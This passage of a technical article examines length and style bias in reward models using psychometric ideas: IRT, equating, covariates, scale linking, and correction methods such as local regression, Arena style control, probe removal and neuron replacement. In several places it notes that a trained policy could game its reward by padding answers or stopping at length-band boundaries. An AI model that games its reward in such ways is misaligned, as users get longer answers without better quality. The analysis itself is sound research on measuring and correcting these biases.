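A single dimension may also suit some criteria better than others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate many-facet models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 small language models. For factual consistency, 75% of the language models' units had larger-than-typical residuals, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, it was 35% for the language models and 57% for people. The language models' quality estimates were more reliable than the human ones (0.95 against 0.86), but the two sets correlated at only 0.37. With only expert human raters and the larger language models,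 the rank correlation was 0.69, so weak raters explain much of the disagreement.

IRT also assumes local independence between criteria, which Sunkavalli's data violate. Each essay received marks for five competencies, and a fit statistic that should be close to 1 ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the marks varied less than independent judgments would. Residuals for different competencies had an average correlation of 0.26. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences every mark.

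In a test on six models, asking for each mark in a separate call reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls are a sensible precaution for rubric rewards, but they are unlikely to remove a length bias because each call includes the same long response. Dependence between criteria also makes standard errors too small. The near-identical prompts that Choi and colleagues use as items have the same problem, since IRT treats one repeated mistake as four pieces of evidence.

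The number of raters matters too, but similar raters add little. If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them is no more precise than averaging two independent raters. A developer who wants to measure length bias would therefore do better to add human raters from varied backgrounds than more language models of the same family. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard IRT estimation was developed.

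### A bias shared by all raters

An analyst can't detect a bias that all the raters share, however many raters there are. As in the earlier example of choosing an anchor among five criteria, the analyst can add any constant c per unit of length to the estimated quality and subtract it from every rater's γ_j without changing the fit. Suppose two human raters each have a length preference of 0.3 and the reward model has one of 0.5. An analyst who assumes that the humans are unbiased will estimate preferences of 0, 0 and 0.2, and will count the other 0.3 per unit of length as quality. From the ratings alone, the analyst can learn only that the reward model favours length by 0.2 more than the humans do.

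*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial way around this by modeling judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared influences such as verbosity, then separating the two without human labels. Zhao, Shin and colleagues prove that this can work under certain conditions, and it reduced error by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks. For length, though, any such method has to fix the value of c by assumption. One could assume that quality and length are unrelated, which would settle c but also treat useful detail as bias.

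The padded pairs described earlier provide better evidence. If padding leaves quality unchanged, θ_A equals θ_B, and the log odds of choosing the longer response are γ_j times the difference in length. We can then estimate each rater's preference for length, γ_j, including the part that all raters share. If padding makes a response worse, the estimate of γ_j will be too low.

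## Can reward scores be equated across lengths, formats or models?

The methods described so far measure how much a reward model favours long responses, whereas equating produces a rule for converting scores that a developer could apply during training. The developer could treat short and long responses as two test forms and convert every long response's score to the short scale. The conversion is easy to calculate, but getting it right requires an outside measure of quality. Equating is better suited to putting different reward models on one scale.

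### Converting a long response's score

Suppose short responses have an average reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while long responses to the same prompts have an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Each score is the margin over a fixed reference response, which cancels the arbitrary constant C(x). One long response scores 4.

Mean equating shifts every long score by the difference between the averages:

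converted score = x − μ_long + μ_short = 4 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0.

Linear equating also matches the standard deviations:

converted score = μ_short + (σ_short / σ_long)(x − μ_long) = 1.0 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6.

Both methods lower the score of an average long response from 2.0 to 1.0. Linear equating lowers high scores more than low ones, so a long response that scores −1 loses 0.4 points, while the one that scores 4 loses 1.4.

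Equipercentile equating matches whole distributions. If F(x) is the share of long responses that score x or less, and G is the same function for short responses, then

converted score = G⁻¹(F(x)).

If both distributions are normal, a score of 4 is at the 79th percentile of the long responses. The 79th percentile of the short ones is 2.6, which matches the result of linear equating. With other shapes the answers differ. For example, if 4 were at the 90th percentile of the long responses and the 90th percentile of the short ones were 3.4, the converted score would be 3.4.

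Percentiles are unsteady where there are few responses, and they have gaps if the reward is a count of rubric criteria. Kernel equating smooths the distributions by replacing each observed score x_j with a small bell curve:

F_h(x) = Σ p_j · Φ((x − a·x_j − (1 − a)·μ) / (a·h)), with a = √(σ² / (σ² + h²)).

Here p_j is the share of responses that score x_j, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and h sets the width of the curves. The factor a keeps the variance unchanged. A very small h gives nearly the equipercentile result, and a very large one gives the linear result.

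### Equal quality at every length

If a reward is the sum of a response's quality and a length bonus b, the gap between the averages has two parts:

μ_long − μ_short = (difference in average quality) + (b_long − b_short).

Mean equating removes the whole gap in average score between long and short responses, including any part that reflects real quality. Suppose long responses score 1.0 higher on average, and human ratings show that 0.6 of that gap is real quality. The shift should then be 0.4, so a long response that scored 4 should get 3.6 rather than the 3.0 that mean equating gives it. Without an anchor such as human ratings, equating assumes that average quality is equal at every length.

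Narrower bands still require this assumption. As they shrink, mean equating turns into subtracting the average reward of responses of about the same length, which is how local-average calibration works. The more flexible methods assume more. Linear equating assumes that quality is equally spread in both groups, and equipercentile equating assumes that, for example, the long response at the 90th percentile is exactly as good as the short one at that percentile.

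Length bands also make scores jump at the boundaries. If a boundary is at 200 words, a response that grows from 200 words to 201 loses a whole point under the unanchored mean shift. A policy could learn to stop at 200 words even when the question needs a longer answer.

### Ways to collect the data

In the simplest design, the same people take both test forms. Developers can do this for formatting by scoring each response with and without its headings and bold type. The average difference shows how much the formatting adds to the score, though some of that may be deserved if the formatting helps readers.

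A testing company can also give each form to a random half of its test takers. The equivalent for length would be to randomly tell a language model to write a short or a long answer. This balances the prompts, but it doesn't make the two sets of answers equally good. A student's ability exists before they get a test form, but an answer's quality depends on what the model writes after it gets the length instruction. Padding a random half of finished answers is a closer equivalent, but a reward model may treat padding differently from useful detail.

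If the groups differ, both need a common anchor, such as human ratings. Suppose the ratings average 5.0 for short responses and 5.3 for long ones, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group. Chained linear equating converts the long score to a rating using the long responses, then converts that rating to a short score using the short responses:

4 → 5.3 + (1.0 / 2.5)(4 − 2.0) = 6.1

6.1 → 1.0 + (2.0 / 1.0)(6.1 − 5.0) = 3.2.

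Chaining lowers the score of an average long response from 2.0 to 1.6, so the response keeps the 0.6 points it deserves. The response that scored 4 ends up below the 3.6 it gets from the simple shift, because chaining also adjusts for the wider spread of scores among long responses.

Poststratification instead estimates how short responses would have scored if they had the same distribution of ratings as long ones. If ratings and rewards correlate at 0.7 among short responses, each rating point predicts 1.4 reward points rather than 2. The long responses' advantage of 0.3 rating points then accounts for 0.42 reward points of the gap, and equating removes the other 0.58 instead of 0.4.

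Moses (2025) reports in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that poststratification generally has less total error when the groups are similar, and that chaining is less biased when they are not. Chaining therefore seems the better choice for long and short responses. But chained linear equating estimates the quality gap between them correctly only if the ratings and rewards are equally reliable. If the rewards are noisier, it overestimates the quality of long responses.

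### Do length bands meet the requirements?

Equating has six usual requirements, which Moses describes as aspirations that real tests rarely meet in full. Length bands clearly meet two of them. The conditions of measurement are equal, because the same reward model scores every response in the same way. The conversion is symmetric, because a score of 4 for a long response becomes 2.6 on the short scale, and 2.6 converts back to 4.

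It is less clear whether reward scores measure the same construct in each length band. A one-sentence answer to a factual question mainly needs to be accurate, while a 900-word answer also has to be well organised and avoid repetition. Equating scores between neighbouring bands is therefore easier to defend than equating them between distant ones.

The bands should also be equally and highly reliable, which a developer can check by correlating rewards with ratings in each band. Unequal reliability can distort selection even if the averages are right. Suppose four short and four long responses are equally good, and the reward model's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the short ones and 1 for the long ones. A long response then wins best-of-eight selection about 74% of the time.

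Equity means that a test taker of any ability has no reason to prefer one form. Wallin and Wiberg (2024), in *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating*, write the condition as

F(converted score | θ) = F(score on the other form | θ) for every θ,

where θ is ability. If θ is the quality of a response, this is nearly Meredith's definition of measurement invariance. Equity matters more for a policy than for a student, because students rarely choose their form and a policy chooses its length every time. Suppose a reward model overrates weak long responses by 0.8 and good ones not at all. A shift of 0.4 may be right on average, but the policy can still gain by lengthening its weak answers.

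The last requirement is population invariance: the conversion should be the same whichever group of responses the developer uses to estimate it. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how far a conversion falls short of this. One applies to a single score x:

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g · (e_g(x) − e(x))²) / σ_short.

Here e_g(x) is the conversion estimated in subgroup g, w_g is the subgroup's share of the responses, and e(x) is the overall conversion. Suppose half the prompts are technical, and the length bonus is 0.1 on those and 0.7 on the rest. The overall conversion subtracts 0.4 from every long answer, which is 0.3 too much for technical answers and 0.3 too little for the others, so the RMSD is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15. The bonuses are likely to differ in practice, since length mattered much less on technical questions in the experiments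 by Singhal and colleagues.

Testing programmes often ignore differences of less than half a score point, because rounding tends to hide them. Rewards aren't rounded, and a gap of under 0.02 was enough for FsfairX to pick the false answer about leaves. A developer should instead compare the error with the usual margin between competing responses.

Moses warns that some of the most serious problems arise when a testing programme estimates a conversion in one group and applies it to another. Training a policy on converted scores does the same thing. A shift of 0.4 remains correct only if the reward model overrates the policy's new long responses by as much as it overrated the old ones.

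### Covariates instead of an anchor

Some exams share no questions, so analysts use background facts about the test takers, such as school type, to adjust for differences in ability. The key assumption, as Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026) state in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, is that people who match on these facts would have the same distribution of scores on a given form, whichever group they came from.

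The language model that generated a response could be one covariate for reward scores. Suppose a strong model generated 70% of the long responses and 30% of the short ones, and a weak model generated the rest.

| Writer | Average reward, long | Average reward, short |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Weak model | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| All responses | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighted to half from each | 1.8 | 1.2 |

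After reweighting cuts the gap from 1.0 to 0.6, a mean shift lowers the long response's score from 4 to 3.4. Based on the human ratings, the bias is only 0.4, so this adjustment still removes 0.2 points of real quality. It assumes that a model's long answers are no better than its short ones.

When there are many covariates, the analyst can combine them into a propensity score, here the estimated probability that a response is long, and compare long and short responses with similar scores. Adjusting for covariates that length affects, such as the number of headings or facts, can introduce new bias.

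Studies of school and admissions tests have found mixed results for equating with covariates. Wallin and Wiberg used sex, age and verbal score to equate two forms of the quantitative section of Sweden's college admissions test. Verbal score, the best of the three, correlated at about 0.5 with the quantitative score, compared with 0.81 for a 24-question anchor. For test takers with low or middling anchor scores, the covariate methods differed from the anchor method by more than half a point over much of the scale. In simulations, the covariate methods did about as well as the anchor method. Wallin and Wiberg call covariates a "better than nothing" option and recommend including anchor questions where possible.

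Laukaityte, Wallin and Wiberg (2025), in *Combining Propensity Scores and Common Items for Test Score Equating*, found that using propensity scores and an anchor together generally worked better than using either alone. In one simulated comparison, propensity scores without an anchor were so biased under poststratification that the main chart omits them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the study judged one of the anchor methods against a different benchmark, but it still gives little support for relying on covariates alone.

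If a second reward model's score is used as the covariate, it may have a length bias too. Vařejková and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in exams, where the covariate is a score from another test with several forms. They first equated the covariate across groups and then used it to equate the main test. In simulations where one group took a version of the covariate test that was 10 points easier, this extra step greatly reduced bias. It changed the converted scores by 4.9 to 6.7 points on average when the two tests were strongly related, and by 2.1 to 2.8 points when they were less strongly related.

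The extra step made little difference to real English scores from a national school-leaving exam, probably because the covariate test was equally hard each year. A score of 70 out of 95 in spring 2019 became 61.9 without the step and 62.3 with it. More importantly for reward models, the simulated covariate could be equated only because two other covariates fully explained the difference between the groups. Equating a second reward model across lengths would need an equally good explanation of why long and short responses differ in quality, and a developer who had that explanation could use it to equate the first reward model directly.

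*CHARM* (2025) uses whole language models as its anchor. It recalibrated preference data with scores from Chatbot Arena and trained five existing reward models on the result. The reward models' scores on RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points on average, while training on the uncalibrated data gave little or no improvement. Such an anchor can reduce a reward model's preference for one language model's style, but it doesn't show whether that model's long answers deserve higher scores than its short ones.

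### Putting reward models on one scale

Linking two reward models is easier because both can score the same responses, a design that *Dual Optimal* calls common-person equating. Fatigue and practice effects, which can spoil this design with human test takers, don't occur with reward models.

Raw scores can differ greatly between reward models. *RewardVerse* (2026) remapped the outputs of six video-scoring models to a range of 1 to 5 and compared them. VideoReward scored most videos near the bottom of the range, while VisionReward scored many near the top.

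The unit of the reward scale matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight τ. In the earlier example, where τ was 0.04, an advantage of 0.1 multiplied a response's relative probability by about 12. If every reward is doubled, the advantage becomes 0.2 and the factor becomes about 148. A developer who replaces a reward model without converting its scores or changing τ may therefore get a very different policy, even if both models rank every response identically. Training methods that divide rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt largely avoid this problem.

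The unit also matters when a developer averages scores from several reward models. Suppose model A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and model B's have a standard deviation of 4. If A scores the first of two responses 1.5 points higher and B scores the second 2 points higher, the second has the higher raw average. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation changes the gaps to 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the first response the higher average.

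*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) standardises each judge's scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a scale factor, both estimated on data kept apart from training and testing. For reward models, the scale factor should be the standard deviation of scores for responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts, but its average scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of all its scores together is then about 2.2, and dividing by 2.2 instead of 1 would give the model less than half its proper weight.

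Some common conversions put scores on the same scale without ensuring that they are comparable. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) rescales rewards from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values in each reward system. This keeps the order within a system, but one extreme score can move all the others, and 0.8 in one system need not mean the same quality as 0.8 in another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding the ranks across judges, and suggests learning the conversion from a common target instead.

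Human choices can provide that target. *WildReward* (2026) converts the score difference d between two responses into a probability:

P(first response preferred) = σ(a·d + b).

It estimated a and b on half of one benchmark's data, and on the other half the probabilities were off by 2.76% on average. To link several reward models, a developer could fit a separate a for each and set b to zero, so that swapping the two responses swaps their probabilities. If a is 0.5 for one model and 2 for another, a difference of 2 points on the first and 0.5 points on the second both mean the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred.

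This is prediction rather than equating. It gives an inaccurate reward model a small a, which shrinks the model's scores, while equating would give them the same spread as an accurate model's scores. Moses notes that one could align the scales of independent random numbers, and the result would predict nothing. For tests that are similar but not interchangeable, Moses reports a proposed minimum correlation of 0.866, at which predicting one score from the other halves the uncertainty. Two reward models whose scores for responses to the same prompt have a lower correlation probably need prediction rather than equating.

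Rescaling can also remove useful information. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) tested a calibration meant to even out the contributions of different rubric criteria. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, the share of response groups ranked exactly right fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. The largest fall in any setting was 15 points, even though the calibration used the correct labels. The original differences in the size of the criteria's contributions apparently helped the ranking.

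### Why a common scale leaves length bias in place

Like the PEBS adjustment, a common scale applies one increasing function to every score, which preserves their order. Best-of-n selection therefore returns the same response, whether or not that response is padded. Equating length bands can change the order only because it uses a different function for each band. For example, a long response that scores 4 ranks above a short one that scores 3, but linear equating lowers the long response's score to 2.6, so the short one ranks first.

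A curved conversion can still affect reinforcement learning, because it changes the size of the gaps between scores. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the relationship between reward and rank varied from prompt to prompt. Replacing each score with its percentile among responses to the same prompt amounts to equipercentile equating, with each prompt treated as a separate test form. If padding moves an answer from the 95th percentile to the 99th, its reward rises by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many raw points separate the two, so the incentive to pad is weaker but remains.

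### Successive versions of a reward model

Testing programmes have to keep a scale steady over many years. Each new link between test forms adds random error, so the scale can drift over a long chain of links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 points, a chain of nine has a standard error of 0.3 points. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones, which reduced the harm from any single bad link.

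Developers can avoid a chain of conversions between versions if they keep the first reward model and a fixed set of responses. Each new version scores the set, and the developer links those scores directly to the original model's. Essay programmes do something similar when they have current raters re-mark old essays to check whether marking has become stricter. The set also needs fresh responses from the current policy, scored by both the new and original models, because a conversion that fits old responses may not fit new ones.

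Estimating the conversion separately for short and long responses helps check for length bias. Suppose the old and new versions agree on average for short responses, but the new one scores long responses 0.5 points lower after conversion to the old scale. The new version then gives long responses 0.5 points less advantage over short ones than the old version does. Only an outside anchor can show whether the old version scored long responses too high or the new one scores them too low.

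## How are scores adjusted after the reward model is trained?

Developers have mostly corrected reward models without psychometrics, using a penalty, a regression or an edit to the model's internal activations. These adjustments take little compute because they don't require retraining the reward model. Several of them treat the whole association between score and length as bias, whereas a DIF test compares long and short responses of equal quality.

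| Adjustment | What it removes | Data needed | What it holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A set amount per character | None | Nothing |
| Local regression | The average score at each length | Scored responses | Nothing |
| Leaderboard regression | A length term estimated from votes | Votes on many language models' responses | The average strength of each language model |
| Probe removal | The direction in the activations that separates wordy from concise answers | Wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions | Correctness |
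| Neuron replacement | Variation in neurons that track length or format | Responses with measured features, and labelled pairs for tuning | Nothing |

### The fixed length penalty

The simplest adjustment subtracts the same amount for every character:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − α · (number of characters).

The developer chooses α instead of estimating it. A common choice is 0.001, which subtracts one point per 1,000 characters from a response's score. In the earlier example about autumn leaves, FsfairX scored the long, false answer 0.0156 points above the short, correct one. With this penalty, the correct answer wins if it is at least 16 characters shorter. But a long answer whose quality merits a half-point lead also loses if it is more than 500 characters longer.

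One value of α can't suit every reward model, because their scores are on different scales. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied a penalty of 0.001 to 33 reward models on RewardBench. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.293 to 0.209. The penalty changed no decisions for some models with a strong preference for length, while others came to prefer short responses. The four newer models tested by Fein and colleagues already scored wordy maths solutions too low, so any length penalty would make that error worse.

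The right penalty also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% of AlpacaEval pairs, so the same α has a larger effect on AlpacaEval.

### Local regression

Huang and colleagues proposed estimating the length effect from the reward scores themselves. They assume that each score is a sum,

r(x, y) = true score + b(ℓ),

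where ℓ is the length of the response and the bias b depends only on length. Their simplest version estimates b(ℓ) as the average score of all responses within a set distance of length ℓ, which amounts to mean equating with very narrow bands.

That distance is hard to choose. A narrow band contains few responses, and in a wide one the bias may change from one end to the other. The main version therefore uses locally weighted regression:

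1. For each length, take a fixed fraction of the data with the nearest lengths.
2. Fit a straight line of score against length, giving more weight to nearer lengths.
3. Reduce the weight of responses far from the line, and refit several times.
4. Subtract the height of the line at that length from the response's score.

This adjustment requires only the responses' scores and lengths, with no human ratings. Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred responses are enough to estimate the curve.

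The method can do without ratings because of a strong assumption:

average of (true score of A − true score of B) = 0, for every pair of lengths ℓ_A and ℓ_B.

Local averaging assumes that responses of any two lengths are equally good on average. In the earlier equating example, only 0.4 of the 1.0-point gap between long and short responses was bias. If a long response scores 4 and a short one 3.2, local averaging subtracts the full 1.0 from the long response, which then loses 3 to 3.2. Subtracting only 0.4 would keep the long response ahead, 3.6 to 3.2.

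On RewardBench, plain local regression cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. The best-known result, an average accuracy gain of 3.11 points across the 33 models, comes from a version that applied the length penalty first. Accuracy fell for four models with that version and for five with the plain one, by about a point at most.

In principle, the penalty should have no effect. If every score falls by 0.001 per character, the fitted lines fall by the same amount, and subtracting them gives the same result as before. The versions with and without the penalty left nearly identical correlations with length on RewardBench, but they gave quite different results on AlpacaEval, so they probably differed in other settings too.

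The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the method removes bias, because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same responses they used to fit the curve. Subtracting a fitted curve of score against length leaves little correlation with length, whether or not the long responses deserved their scores. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because it depends on preference labels that the regression didn't use.

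Another problem is that the regression pools responses to different prompts, each with its own arbitrary constant C(x). Suppose a reward model has no length bias, but C(x) rises steadily from 0 for prompts that usually get 500-character responses to 2 for prompts that usually get 2,500-character ones. The fitted curve then rises by about one point per 1,000 characters. If two responses to the same prompt differ by 300 characters, the correction wrongly subtracts about 0.3 points more from the longer one. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve would avoid this, but it requires several responses per prompt.

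Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval. They measured "gameability", which is how much a language model's win rate changed when it was prompted to give more detailed or more concise answers. Gameability ranged from 12.1% to 37.8% with the fixed penalty and from 9.0% to 11.8% with local regression. Prompting for detail can improve an answer, so lower gameability is desirable only if the extra detail is worth little.

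The same method works for other features that can be counted. Calibrating for the number of list items raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points on average.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Leaderboards rank language models rather than individual responses, which makes a partial form of matching possible. AlpacaEval uses a judge to compare each language model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. Its regression has roughly this form:

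log odds of preferring the model's answer = model term + instruction term + φ · tanh(d / s).

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, an answer already much longer than the baseline answer gains little from further length. After fitting the regression, the analyst sets d to zero and recalculates the win rate.

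Suppose φ is 0.5 and a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.38, so the model wins 59% of comparisons before the adjustment and 50% after it.

The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's users also tend to choose longer answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge had favoured length more than they did. This conflicts with the Bridge estimates described earlier, in which the judges favoured length less than people do.

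The model term controls for each language model's average strength but not for the quality of each response. If a model's longer answers are better than its shorter ones, the regression counts the improvement as a length effect.

Applying the regression to a reward model during training is harder. Huang and colleagues note that it requires a record of which language model wrote each response and which instruction the response answered. Even with that information, all the responses in a training run may come from a single policy, in which case they share the same model term and the partial matching disappears.

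### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models from people's votes, using a Bradley-Terry model with one strength β per language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for length and formatting. LMSYS is the research group that started the site, which is now a company called Arena. The extended model is

log odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_s · z_s,

where each z_s is a normalised version of

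(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B).

The denominator makes the length difference proportional, so a 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of features:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
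| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of z is a standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that when answers from two equally strong models differ in length by that much, the longer one wins about 56% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of lists comes from length, because the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length.

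Controlling for both length and formatting lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus to 8th, while controlling for length alone raised it only to 14th, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. A model's change in rank also depends on how its style differs from its competitors'.

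Like the AlpacaEval regression, this one compares language models of equal strength, not responses of equal quality. LMSYS acknowledges that useful content can make an answer both longer and better. In its example, one answer to a reasoning question explains each step. If users prefer that answer for its reasoning, the regression still attributes part of the preference to length.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the response, which a language model sorted into five categories. The length coefficient was 0.238, close to its earlier value. The coefficient for tone was 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004).

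Tone is sometimes part of a response's quality rather than a nuisance covariate. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me". These prompts ask for a harsh answer, so adjusting scores to remove the effect of tone would also remove credit for doing what the user asked.

### How Arena ranks models now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025, it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This is a failure of population invariance, because a coefficient estimated on chat responses doesn't carry over to search responses.

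In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that appear in the middle of an ordinary conversation. In these, users favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so the regression now also has a term for each of these biases. Both adjustments are easier to defend than one for length, since neither a response's position on the screen nor the maker of an earlier response is part of its quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

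Since July 2026, users have also been able to choose a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%. Arena built it by labelling more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. The weighting makes accuracy count for more, but it doesn't match responses on accuracy before estimating the effect of length. An analyst could use the same labels to do that by adding the difference in accuracy between the two responses to the style regression. The length coefficient would then estimate the effect of length for equally accurate responses.

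Arena also trained its own reward model on millions of votes and uses it to rank new language models before enough people have voted. For language models released after the training data ends, these ranks correlate at more than 0.98 with those from human votes. Arena feeds the reward model's preferences into its usual ranking method, so any style control changes only the ranking of language models. The score of each response still includes any preference for length that the reward model learned from voters.

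### Removing a direction from the activations

Two methods from 2026 change the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. Fein and colleagues call theirs mechanistic reward shaping. It starts with pairs of correct solutions to the same maths problem, one concise and one wordy. For each solution, they record h, the list of activations in the reward model's final layer after the last token. They average h over the wordy solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe, along which wordy and concise solutions differ most on average.

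To score a new response, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the removal is complete. To correct several biases at once, they first make the probes perpendicular to one another so that nothing is removed twice.

If the last step of the reward model is linear, so that r = w · h for some list of weights w, the adjustment subtracts

α(p · h)(w · p)

from the score. The first bracket measures how wordy the response looks inside the model, and the second how much the model rewards wordiness. Suppose p · h is 3 for a wordy response and 1 for a concise one. If w · p is 0.2, the wordy response loses 0.4 points relative to the concise one. If w · p is −0.2, it gains 0.4. The same procedure can therefore correct a reward model that overrates long responses and one that underrates them.

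Of the five adjustments, this is the closest to a DIF analysis, because both solutions in each pair are correct. But if the wordy solutions are also harder to follow, removing the probe will reduce the reward for clear writing.

The effect on two of the reward models shows why matching matters. For the older DeBERTa model, which overrated wordy solutions, the pooled correlation between score and length on RewardBench2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which underrated them, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. Local regression would have pushed both correlations toward zero. On Skywork-Llama-8B, it would have lowered the scores of long responses, which the matched maths solutions indicate were already too low.

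Removing the length probe reduced average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the loss is not significant, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. Removing the probe also reduced the correlation between score and length among candidate answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that best-of-n selection compares.

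Complete removal can be too strong. In a test on confidence, Fein and colleagues added a statement of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They checked whether it preferred higher confidence on questions where it could identify the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence probes completely raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. A developer therefore needs labelled data to choose α as well as to build the probe.

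The examples used to build the probe matter too. Fein and colleagues built a new probe for the open-ended prompts in AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from maths problems. Most of these prompts have no single correct answer to check against, so it is harder to guarantee that the examples are equal in quality.

### Replacing the activations of individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons throughout the network to correct five biases at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they calculate the correlation between each neuron's activation and each feature. They select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and fix their activations at the median whenever the reward model scores a response.

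They describe the result as a controlled direct effect, a term from causal inference. An ordinary score difference reflects every route by which two responses can affect the reward. Fixing the selected neurons at the same values m* for both responses blocks the routes that pass through those neurons:

adjusted difference = r(A, m*) − r(B, m*).

This isolates the effect of content only if the selected neurons encode only format. The selection method doesn't ensure that, because it doesn't compare responses of equal quality. A neuron that tracks the amount of useful detail would also correlate with length, and fixing its activation would remove a legitimate part of the reward. Most of the selected neurons are in the early layers, which is some evidence that they respond to surface features.

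Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with the fixed penalty and local regression on two reward models. RM-Bench presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The better answer is the more elaborate one in its Easy split and the plainer one in its Hard split.

| Reward model and adjustment | RewardBench, better response longer | RewardBench, better response shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
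|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron replacement | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM, none | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| Local regression | 90.6% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
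| Neuron replacement | 90.2% | 89.4% | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on the Easy and Hard splits. Local regression nearly achieves this for GRM, reducing the gap from 41 points to less than 3. For FsfairX it overcorrects, turning a 39-point gap in favour of elaborate answers into a 20-point gap in favour of plain ones. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the reversal can't be seen from overall accuracy alone.

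Shinoda and colleagues stress that neuron replacement avoids the losses that the other methods cause when the better response is longer. But for FsfairX it also leaves the bias almost unchanged. The gap on RewardBench stays at about 17 points, and the gap on RM-Bench grows slightly. This may be partly because tuning selected only 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, compared with 21,500 of 1.2 million for GRM. The method reversed the decision in the autumn leaves example, where the short, correct answer now wins by 0.0625 points.

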